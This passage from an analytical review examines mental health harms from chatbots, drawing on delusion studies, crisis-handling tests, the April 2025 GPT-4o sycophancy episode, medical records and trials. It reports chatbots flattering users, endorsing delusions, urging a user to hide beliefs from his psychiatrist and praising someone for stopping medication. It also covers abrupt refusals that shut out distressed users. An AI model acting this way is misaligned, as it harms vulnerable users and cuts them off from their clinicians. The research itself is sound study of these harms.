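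Real logs only partly address this objection, because the people in them may already have been falling ill. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin places AI in a long line of technologies that have featured in delusions, including radios and satellites. Radios could not have made those people ill by agreeing with them. Someone developing psychosis in 2026 may talk to a chatbot about it just because talking to chatbots is now common, and if the chatbot is sycophantic, the log will make it look like a cause. Morrin points out that radios, unlike chatbots, never replied. That difference makes a causal role more plausible but doesn't establish one, and patients' reports and records can't fully settle the question.

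Even if the illness came first, collusion could delay treatment and so contribute to what therapy researchers call deterioration. GPT-4o endorsed Lee's wish to keep his beliefs from his psychiatrist, and Gemini told him not to describe his "awakening" to the psychiatrist.

It is also unclear whether refusing to agree would help. If contradicting a delusion seldom changes it in a clinic, the same may be true in a chatbot conversation, and a user can switch to a more agreeable chatbot far more easily than a patient can change therapists. GPT-5.2 sometimes treated the delusional parts of Lee's earlier conversation as metaphor, and Nicholls and colleagues worry that a user could experience this as withdrawal from a shared story, or even as gaslighting. Mehta and colleagues measured the effect of a chatbot's endorsements but not of its corrections. None of these studies shows that a real person's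 delusion weakened because a chatbot handled it well.

That is a good reason to avoid blunt correction, but it doesn't justify agreement. The therapist in the smoke alarm example didn't expect to change the woman's mind in one session. He avoided giving her new evidence for the belief and kept her in contact with someone who doubted it, and a chatbot can do both. Developers also have ways to make it do so more often. In SIM-VAIL, replacing one of the user's messages with a calmer one made the chatbot's next reply much safer, so the kind of person it is talking to doesn't fully determine its behaviour. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of language in long conversations, found that telling the model at each turn how delusional the language had become could reduce or even reverse the growth of delusional language.

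Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to run an experiment in which a chatbot encourages people's delusions. Researchers could still compare two careful responses. With clinicians supervising, they could randomly assign people with mild unusual beliefs to a chatbot that gently asks about the evidence or to one that says plainly that it disagrees. A month later, they could measure how certain participants are of their beliefs and whether they are still talking to their families and doctors.

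## Refusals, crisis referrals and sudden model changes

A chatbot can disagree gently and keep a distressed person talking, but the person may leave if it abruptly stops engaging or if the company replaces a familiar model overnight. Therapists have long studied what happens when patients feel that their therapist has withdrawn.

### Ruptures and repairs

A *rupture* is a breakdown in the collaboration between therapist and patient, or a strain in the bond between them. Suppose a man describing his father's death sees his therapist glance at the clock. He may go quiet and give short answers for the rest of the hour, or he may angrily tell her that she is only there for the money. To repair the rupture, she could raise it herself, ask how it felt to him, and admit that she looked at the clock.

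Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, pooled four studies of 301 clients and found that ruptures were associated with worse outcomes (a correlation of −0.21). That accounts for about 4% of the variation in outcomes, and part of the association may arise because patients who are doing badly have more reason to quarrel with their therapists. Two earlier meta-analyses they cite linked repair to better outcomes, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.29, but people who are improving may also find it easier to repair a rupture. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* reports that one meta-analysis of training therapists in repair found no statistically significant benefit to patients, although an earlier one had. Repair is sensible and probably helps, but the evidence that it causes improvement is weak.

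Patients' own accounts give a better idea of how a rupture hurts. Curran, Parry and colleagues (2019) combined 32 research studies with 27 first-hand testimonies in *How Does Therapy Harm?*. People described feeling silenced, devalued or blamed by a therapist who had more power than they did. Some felt "suddenly left high and dry" when therapy stopped without a review, a plan or a chance to talk about the ending. The team chose the most detailed accounts of harm, so they can't say how often it happens. Most of their themes matched a separate set of interviews they used as a check, but the difficulties over endings did not appear there.

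*Termination of psychotherapy* (Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran, 2025), a review of 67 articles, found that patients felt more hurt and anger when the therapist ended treatment. Patients whose therapists simply stopped replying felt anxious and resentful and often wondered what they had done wrong, though these feelings faded with time. When a departing therapist handed a patient over to a colleague, a meeting between the old and new therapists eased the change. Even an ending set by the programme can feel abrupt. *Unfinished business*, based on interviews with trauma patients who had not responded to a 24-session therapy, quotes one who felt "like a dog being thrown out of a moving train".

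### The abrupt-refusal hypothesis

A rupture requires someone who has confided in a helper and a helper who then withdraws, and a conversation with a chatbot can include both. Suppose a woman has spent an hour telling a chatbot about her divorce, and it has replied warmly. She then writes that some nights she hopes she won't wake up. The next message says the chatbot can't continue this conversation and gives a telephone number. The model may have been trained to reply this way, or a separate program that scans for dangerous content may have replaced the model's reply. She can't tell which happened, and nobody repairs the rupture in either case.

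Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a sudden refusal can make a user feel ashamed or abandoned just after she has taken the risk of speaking, and less willing to tell anyone else. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and present it as a hypothesis. Their main example is an anonymous post on the Chinese platform RedNote by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. The rest of their argument is an analogy with therapy, where dropping a patient without a transition counts as abandonment.

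They also propose a gentler procedure. The chatbot would explain its limits early on, acknowledge the user's distress when a limit applies, say plainly that the limit comes from its design and not from anything the user did, and offer a few options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. Much of this resembles how a therapist repairs a rupture. The early explanation is the riskiest part, because a user who learns at the outset that some subjects set off safety rules may decide never to mention them, although therapists also tell new patients when they would have to break confidentiality. The extra steps would also delay the referral too long for someone in immediate danger.

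The hypothesis would be fairly easy to test in people who are sad but not suicidal. Researchers could randomly assign them to receive either a scripted refusal with a referral or a reply that gives the same referral and continues the conversation, then ask a week later whether they had confided in anyone. Until someone runs this study, we won't know whether the harm is common.

### After the user says no

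By autumn 2026, leading models seldom broke off a conversation in this way when researchers tested them directly. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each conversation began with a statement of suicidal thoughts. The mildest was a wish not to wake up, and the most severe was an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the script declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The script then changed the subject to medieval history.

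All the chatbots recommended help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. After the first refusal, they differed widely from one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, so it nearly always stopped at once. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies to refusals. The scenario that worries Ni and Yang may therefore have become less common, but the study used developers' access to the models, so it would have missed any filters that consumer apps add.

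How often a model repeats a referral is a poor measure of care by itself. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its referrals nearly as often and asked about safety in 90.7% of those replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal.

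Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked why the user didn't want it or what stood in the way. Programmes that train ordinary people to respond to a suicidal friend teach them to ask about these obstacles as part of persuading the friend to get help. Someone may have no money, or may have called a helpline before and waited forty minutes. Repeating a telephone number ten times to someone who is afraid of the police turning up doesn't address the fear, and it may well feel as rigid and inattentive as the treatment that Curran's patients described.

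The chatbots that gave up soonest also tended to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 models). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 responded to the user's first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" and a question about safety. This reply avoids a rupture, but it also accepts the role of sole confidant, which can lead to dependency. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated user never softened or explained a refusal, as a real person might.

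### Tests of crisis handling

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Nearly all the models in this study would have passed a check of their first reply. Chatbots have more trouble with less direct statements. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports on Scale AI's DistressBench test. In about 35% of its conversations, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised a user's distress but did not refer them to help. This happened most often in exchanges of several turns. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, describes the same pattern.

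The two results are compatible if models give a well-practised response to a plain statement in the first message, but only sympathy when distress emerges gradually. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, is consistent with this. It sent 2,046 messages to five models and used another model, checked against human experts, to score the replies. The replies to explicit disclosures were generally reliable. All five models did worse with indirect or ambiguous signs of risk, and relied heavily on stock phrases. Several were small or cheap models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

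The test with the most clinical input is VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026). A language model plays 100 invented users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide, in conversations of up to 30 turns. A second model then judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, that clinicians helped to write. Clinicians who applied the same questions agreed well with one another (0.77 after allowing for chance, where 1 is perfect), and the judging model agreed with them about as well. Breaking the judgement into narrow questions seems to have helped, since clinicians agreed much less when they rated chatbots' replies for general concern in the SIM-VAIL audit. Good agreement shows that people can apply the questions consistently, but it can't show that a chatbot that does well on them saves more lives.

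Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and rated each model on five dimensions instead of ranking them by a single number. Spring Health, which co-led the work, does report a single number for its own product, an assistant that prepares members for a first therapy session. According to Mathew, in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, the assistant scored 76 out of 100 on the first attempt, which already beat general-purpose chatbots, and later scored 82. Spring Health helped design the test, scored its own product on it, and raised the score by fixing the weaknesses it found. That is a good use of a test, but it makes the second score less informative about users the test doesn't include. VERA-MH also covers only text, so it doesn't measure what may be the assistant's main advantage, its ability to pass a person in danger to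 a clinician at any hour.

### A missed crisis or a needless rejection

A chatbot that reacts to every dark remark will reject or alarm people who were in no danger, and one that reacts only to clear statements will miss people who were. The judging rules of VERA-MH treat the second mistake as worse:

| What the judge looks at | "High potential for harm" | "Suboptimal but low potential for harm" |
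|---|---|---|
| Noticing risk | Misses statements that suggest risk | Flags clearly harmless remarks |
| Checking | Doesn't clarify an ambiguous remark | Repeats rigid or unnecessary questions |
| Referring | Gives no crisis resources | Gives too many, or poorly chosen ones |
| Tone | Shames or dismisses the user, or validates too much | Robotic or repetitive |

One case illustrates the reason for this order. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her parents, her best friend or her therapist. Advice to find a therapist would have been useless because she already had one. It would have been more useful to ask whether her therapist knew. Her death can't establish that a different reply would have saved her, but it shows how much may depend on a conversation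 that no other person can see.

Needless alarms are far more numerous, though, and VERA-MH gives them little weight, because only 10 of its 100 invented users are at no risk. In real use the proportions are reversed. OpenAI has estimated that about 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, or 0.15% of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags just 1% of everyone else:

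caught: 0.95 × 1.2 million ≈ 1.1 million

missed: 0.05 × 1.2 million = 60,000

wrongly flagged: 0.01 × 798.8 million ≈ 8 million

This detector wrongly flags seven people for every person it correctly identifies. Acting on its warnings is worthwhile only if the average benefit to someone in danger is more than seven times the average harm to someone who isn't. Asking "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" and giving a crisis line number easily meets that condition, because it causes most people only a moment's awkwardness. Ending the conversation does much more harm, and it may also help the person in danger less. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how the chatbot responds to a warning. If a developer makes the response gentler, false alarms do less harm, and the chatbot can respond to weaker signs. Crisis text in the middle of a therapy exercise is an exception, because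 even a gentle interruption can spoil the treatment.

### Four days in April 2025

Unlike a refusal, a model update can change how a chatbot treats all its users at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within hours, users were posting examples of extravagant flattery. The model praised absurd business ideas and, in one widely shared case, congratulated a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

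OpenAI later said that it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the update had scored well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

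No one knows how many people the update harmed. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI's explanations covered the model's behaviour but not users' health. The rollback restored a version that was still sycophantic.

### Losing a favourite model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were angry at losing a tool they had built their work around. Others wrote that they had lost a friend and that the new model felt cold. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, conceded that withdrawing older models so suddenly had been a mistake, and within days paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again. OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be several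 hundred thousand people.

Companion apps had already caused similar distress. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, and users complained that a partner had turned into a stranger who rebuffed them. The company restored the feature for existing customers the following month.

Sudden model changes look like the forced endings that Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed, and users reacted similarly. Public complaints overstate how common such feelings are, since people who don't mind a change rarely post about it. But those who do mind probably have the fewest other people to turn to, and if a chatbot has told them it isn't going anywhere, only the company can make sure that's true.

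In tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4o endorsed delusions far more often than the later GPT-5.4 did, so keeping every model forever isn't a good solution. Retiring GPT-4o therefore probably protected some users and hurt others, and it may have done both to some people.

Therapists' experience suggests ways to soften the loss. A company could announce the date well ahead, run both models side by side for a month, and let the user write a summary for the new model with the old one's help, as a departing therapist might for a colleague. Character.AI did something similar in late 2025, when it gradually reduced the time under-18s could spend in open-ended chats before ending those chats. No trial has tested these measures. A summary could also carry a false belief from the old model to the new one, so somebody would need to decide what to leave out.

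### One fault, many users

A fault in a conversational AI is more like a faulty batch of a drug than like a bad therapist, who harms only his own patients. In the winter of 2007–08, dialysis patients in several American states began to have sudden allergic reactions. They had different doctors and different illnesses, but investigators found that they had all received heparin, a drug that prevents clots, from the same manufacturer. The company recalled the heparin, which contained a contaminant, and the reactions became much rarer.

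When many people's risk of harm has a shared cause, the number harmed each year varies far more, even if the average is the same. Suppose 10,000 therapists have 50 patients each, and each therapist has a 1% chance per year of going badly wrong and harming all 50. About 100 therapists will do so each year, harming about 5,000 patients, and the total will nearly always be between 4,000 and 6,000. Now suppose the same 500,000 people use a single chatbot that has a 1% chance per year of a bad update that harms them all. The long-run average is still 5,000 a year, but all of the harm happens in about one year out of 100. The chatbot has a 90% chance of harming nobody for ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so a good record is much weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a profession.

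No real update harms everybody. Most people who noticed the flattery of April 2025 took it as a joke, but it may have been dangerous to a man in the early stages of mania. A laboratory can also find the fault in a bad batch of heparin because the batch differs from its specification, whereas the April update did what its training had rewarded. And because a bad batch reaches only some patients, investigators can compare them with the rest. Releasing an update in stages allows the same comparison. If every user receives it on the same day, investigators can still compare reports by model version.

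The comparison predicts that harm from model changes will affect many users at once, appear quickly, and often stop quickly. The April episode fits all three predictions, and it was corrected in four days, faster than a profession could have corrected a bad habit. But restoring the old version would not have undone the harm to someone who stopped taking their medication that weekend or resigned from a job because of a chatbot's praise.

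How quickly a change is reversed also depends on whether users can see it. The flattery and the loss of GPT-4o were obvious, but probably nobody noticed the change that Nepal and colleagues found. They tested two successive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version always stopped recommending outside help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. This may be an improvement, a defect or a side effect of training against needless crisis messages, and the study doesn't show which. If it is a defect, users are unlikely to report it, because the chatbot did what they asked.

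## What reports and trials show about harm from chatbots

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot gave a bad reply, but not that the reply harmed anyone. Evidence about real people comes from personal accounts, news stories, medical records and randomised trials. An account can establish that something happened to someone who used a chatbot, and a medical record adds the judgement of a professional who met the patient. Randomised trials are the best way to tell whether the chatbot caused the outcome, but researchers have mostly run them on the products that seem least likely to do harm.

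### Personal accounts and news stories

Between August 2025 and February 2026, a support group called the Human Line Project collected accounts of harm through a form on its website. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 of them, 95 by people writing about themselves and 90 by relatives, partners and others who knew the person. Clinicians read every account and found a clear description of delusions in 102. Of those, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 involved persecution. In 47, the person believed that the AI was conscious. Four of the 185 accounts described a suicide.

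Delusions of persecution are the most common kind in psychosis generally, but a large number of the delusions in these reports are grandiose. Flattery may explain this, since a flattering chatbot would tend to encourage ideas of greatness more than ideas of persecution. But someone who fears being watched may also be less willing to describe that fear on a website.

The percentages depend heavily on who wrote the account and what the form asked. About 84% of accounts by relatives and others mentioned isolation, compared with about 31% of accounts by people writing about themselves. Relatives may notice a withdrawal that the person doesn't, or they may write only about the worst cases. Their form also asked directly about isolation. It didn't ask about recovery, so the fact that only eight of the 185 accounts mentioned one is weak evidence that the other people stayed ill.

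Most of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and it also began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues mention both changes, but also the simpler explanation that more people were using chatbots. The form went online in August 2025, and people are more likely to report something recent.

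News stories are even more selective. Chung, Bernier and Hudon collected 71 articles about 36 cases for *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 (57%) were about a suicide. The share of cases that ended in suicide may be different, because many newspapers may cover a lawsuit over one death. The articles usually relied on chat logs or screenshots. Only one relied mainly on police or medical documents, and only four raised another possible explanation for what happened. Families can give reporters chat logs, but medical records are confidential, so readers learn much more about what the chatbot wrote than about the rest of the person's life.

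### What medical records add

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, by Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University, reports a search of the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty variant spellings. Of more than 10 million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, 181 notes on 126 patients contained one of these terms. Two researchers judged that using a chatbot might have harmed 38 of these patients. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Mania and obsessions or compulsions each accounted for fewer than five.

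The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their illness or to feel less lonely, and 20 who got help with practical tasks.

These numbers don't give a reliable rate of harm. Dividing the 38 cases by 53,974 gives 0.07%, which is probably too low because staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots. Dividing them by 126 gives 30%, which is probably too high because staff are more likely to write down a use that worries them than a harmless one. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard describes the 38 cases as the tip of the iceberg. He is probably right that many harmful cases went unrecorded, but so did many harmless and helpful uses.

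The Danish criteria could also include patients whose delusions were about a chatbot. A man who believed that ChatGPT was sending him secret signals could count even if it had never agreed with him. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* counts such patients separately. Researchers searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee up to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. They rated 28 as having "AI psychosis", in which conversations with an AI seemed to have contributed to the illness. The same number had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with one, and the other 17 had used AI with no apparent effect on their illness.

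In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, the researchers classed the AI as an amplifier, meaning it reinforced distorted ideas in someone already ill. Yet 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, a larger share than in the other two groups. These findings are compatible because a first episode often develops over weeks or months before anyone diagnoses it, and a chatbot could amplify it during that time. The larger share of first episodes may partly reflect age, since people in a first episode tend to be young and young people use chatbots more. Doctors may also question a new patient more thoroughly than one they have known for years.

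Most of the Vanderbilt cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers attribute this to that model's sycophancy. But ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users after the release, and clinicians became more likely to ask about it, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible.

### Coincidence among 900 million users

OpenAI has published much larger numbers. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Its estimates for suicidal planning and for heightened emotional attachment were each about twice as high. These figures come from OpenAI's own classifiers, as Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*.

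Even if the classifiers were perfect, the figures wouldn't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is more than four times the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year. ChatGPT has so many users that it would receive messages from many people in crisis even if it had no effect on their health. That is a good reason to make sure it responds well to them.

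The same reasoning applies to new illness. Morrin and colleagues give ChatGPT's audience as 900 million people a week. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated that about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Rounding that down to 25 gives:

900,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 225,000

About 225,000 users a year would therefore develop psychosis by coincidence. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. If a quarter of these 225,000 users did so, more than 56,000 a year could have discussed their state of mind with a chatbot while falling ill. A few hundred reported cases could therefore occur even if chatbots caused no psychosis.

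A detailed history of one patient rarely shows whether a chatbot caused the harm either. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old medical professional who developed psychosis for the first time after using a chatbot. She had just had a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call and was taking a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, both of which can contribute to psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another patient's doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. Doctors can make a sensible judgement about such a case, but they can't know what would have happened without the chatbot.

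Coincidence explains why such cases exist, but a chatbot that tells a man he has been chosen to save humanity has still replied badly, even if he would have fallen ill anyway. The reply may also have delayed his treatment.

A lack of extra cases in a clinic is inconclusive too. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says the news led him to expect a wave of patients, but it never came. If chatbots caused 10,000 extra cases of psychosis a year among ChatGPT's users, that would be a serious public health problem, but it would raise the number of new cases by only about 4%. A clinic that normally sees 100 new patients with psychosis a year would see four or five more, and chance alone typically moves its total by about 10 in either direction. Torous's experience is good evidence that chatbots haven't doubled the rate of psychosis, but it can't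 rule out a rise of 4%.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Randomised trials largely avoid this problem, because coincidences should occur about equally often in each group. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot based on a language model, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The 210 participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, with daily reminders to use it, and put the rest on a waiting list. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more in the Therabot group.

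These averages don't show how many people got worse, but the spread of the changes allows a rough estimate. The standard deviation was about 6 points in both groups. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 2% of the Therabot group and 8% of the waiting-list group got worse by at least 6 points, the NHS threshold for deterioration. Those rates are close to those in earlier trials of online CBT with a human guide. But the bell curve is an assumption, and if three users did very badly while everyone else improved, this estimate could easily miss them.

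Therabot's users also had a protection that most chatbot users lack, because staff checked every reply after it was sent. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages, so roughly one reply in 2,000 needed correcting, but if each correction concerned a different user, about one user in eight received an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under staff supervision. Heinz, quoted by Digital Health Insights, thinks no generative AI agent is ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

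Later trials used different products and comparisons. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a generative AI version of the CBT chatbot Woebot with a version that followed fixed rules. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared the app Limbic Care with a digital workbook that taught the same exercises. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* compared the chatbot Kai with group therapy and a waiting list among distressed Israeli students. Kai's results in the table come from ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

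| Chatbot | People | Compared with | Treatment period | Symptoms | Safety findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 | Waiting list | 4 weeks | Less depression, anxiety and concern about weight | Staff intervened 15 times over safety and corrected 13 replies |
| Woebot with generative AI | 160 | Woebot with fixed rules | 2 weeks | Not a main outcome | No serious events and none linked to the product |
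| Limbic Care | 540 | Digital workbook | 6 weeks | No clear difference | Adverse events in 37.0% with the app and 38.3% with the workbook, none serious |
| Kai | 995 | Group therapy or waiting list | 12 weeks | Less anxiety than either; less depression than the waiting list | Brief distress in 4 of 336 with Kai and 5 of 331 in group therapy; no serious events |

Participants reported adverse events about thirty times as often with Limbic Care as with Kai. But McFadyen and colleagues asked participants in the Limbic Care trial about safety every week, and people, including therapy patients, report far more when asked regularly, so the difference doesn't show that Kai is thirty times safer. Comparing groups within each trial is more informative, and in both trials the chatbot and comparison groups had similar rates.

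After 12 weeks, Kai's users scored 2.17 points lower on anxiety than the group therapy participants and 2.15 points lower than people on the waiting list. Kai's advantage over group therapy is less impressive because group therapy had apparently done no better than waiting on this measure. According to EurekAlert!, Kai also had a human support team available at all hours, and the system alerted the team to signs of acute distress.

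Woebot had even tighter safeguards, with software checking every message before it reached the language model and every reply before it reached the user. The researchers later read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules against things like diagnosing people or giving medical advice. But in one reply, the chatbot told a user who felt hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Few therapists would say this to someone in treatment, so a chatbot can pass a safety check and still give bad advice that the rules don't cover.

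A small Czech trial comes closer to everyday use. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no treatment among 185 people. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had fewer depressive symptoms than the untreated group, with no clear difference between them. In the French experiment by Fréget and colleagues, however, depressive feelings rose among people who had to hold a personal conversation with an AI every day.

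The French experiment was more than sixty times larger, so it is better evidence about the average adult. But both results could be right, because people who join a trial of a therapy chatbot may have a problem to work on, while many of the French participants may have had little reason to discuss their feelings every day.

### When a trial finds no serious harm

How reassuring it is to find no serious events depends on how many people a trial observed. If each user has a risk p of serious harm, the chance that none of n users comes to harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers usually look for the value of p at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

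(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of the n users in a trial comes to serious harm, the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 3 / n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The approximation works when the risk is small, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 users and no serious harm, a trial has ruled out only risks above about 3%.

Campellone and colleagues saw no serious events among 81 people using generative AI, so the true risk over those two weeks could have been as high as 3.7%. For the 336 people assigned to Kai, the upper limit on that risk is 0.9% over 12 weeks. That is low for a treatment that helps seriously ill people, but 0.9% of 900 million people is about 8 million. To rule out a risk above one in 10,000, a trial would need about 30,000 users and no serious events. Some events would occur by chance, so the trial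 would also need a large control group.

These trials could therefore easily miss an effect on psychosis. At 25 cases per 100,000 people a year, the expected number among 336 people in 12 weeks is about 0.02. Even if Kai made psychosis ten times as likely, the expected number would be about 0.2, and more than 80% of trials this size would have no cases.

The limits also apply only to people like the participants. The Woebot trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or currently planned or intended to. The Limbic Care trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, and those whose psychiatric medication had recently changed. These exclusions are sensible in an experiment, but they remove many of the people most likely to come to harm. Chung and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found no systematic monitoring of adverse events in trials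 of generative AI chatbots for mental health, and without such monitoring even a large trial will record few of these events.

### Which harms have evidence behind them

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles about harm to mental health from chatbots based on language models. They left out studies that focused on benefits, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It shows that few researchers had measured harm to real users by November 2025, when the search ended.

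| Subject | Articles | Typical evidence | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument and opinion | 0 |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests of chatbots' replies | 1 |
| Cognitive overreliance | 15 | Correlations, interviews and experiments | 3 |
| Dependence | 36 | Surveys taken at one time | 1 |
| AI psychosis | 7 | Argument and theory | 0 |

The best-supported harm is *cognitive overreliance*, in which people hand mental work to a chatbot and get worse at doing it themselves. In experiments, people performed worse on later tasks, although results for critical thinking are mixed. Research on therapy gave little reason to expect this, because therapists don't do tasks such as writing essays for their patients. The closest parallel is a patient who leaves decisions to the therapist and loses confidence in making them. Nobody has studied the long-term effects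 of overreliance or shown that it is worse with chatbots than with other tools that do mental work for people.

More articles cover dependence than any other harm, but few can separate cause from effect. One study followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. The study surveyed them only twice, so it could have missed an effect of dependence on later anxiety or depression. It still supports the view that many people become dependent because they are already distressed.

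Measurement is another problem. In one survey, 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, a share so high that it probably includes a good deal of ordinary reliance. Many such questionnaires come from research on smartphone or internet addiction, and no one has checked any of them against a clinician's assessment.

The evidence on AI psychosis has improved since the search ended. Six of the seven articles were purely theoretical or conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots' replies to invented users. Researchers have since published the Danish and Vanderbilt records and an analysis of real chat logs from people with delusions. These show that chatbots do endorse real users' delusions and that some of those users need psychiatric care, but not how many would have needed it without using a chatbot.

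Some of these findings fit the clinical predictions well. Structured online CBT programmes reduce deterioration on average, and trials of therapy chatbots suggest that they do too. Clinicians warn that agreeing with a delusion that has already begun strengthens it, which matches the Vanderbilt researchers' description of AI as an amplifier. The Danish notes described some patients who used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessions and others who used them to restrict calories. Diel and colleagues also describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Those users compared the loss to a death, much as research on abruptly ended therapy would suggest.

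But the number of reports about a harm is a poor guide to how common it is. Most of the reports describe delusions, and few mention reassurance seeking. A man with grandiose delusions may lose his job or end up in hospital, where someone will record what happened. A man who asks a chatbot every night whether he hit a cyclist will probably still go to work the next morning, and no newspaper will report it. Researchers would find this harm only by looking for it, and the trials of therapy chatbots mostly measured general symptoms and satisfaction. Researchers could also use the transcripts to count how often each user asks for the same reassurance.

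## Detecting deterioration in individual users

Even a trial with 30,000 users wouldn't show a company which of them were getting worse in a given week. Therapists have to make that judgement about every patient, and they do it poorly.

### Therapists' forecasts

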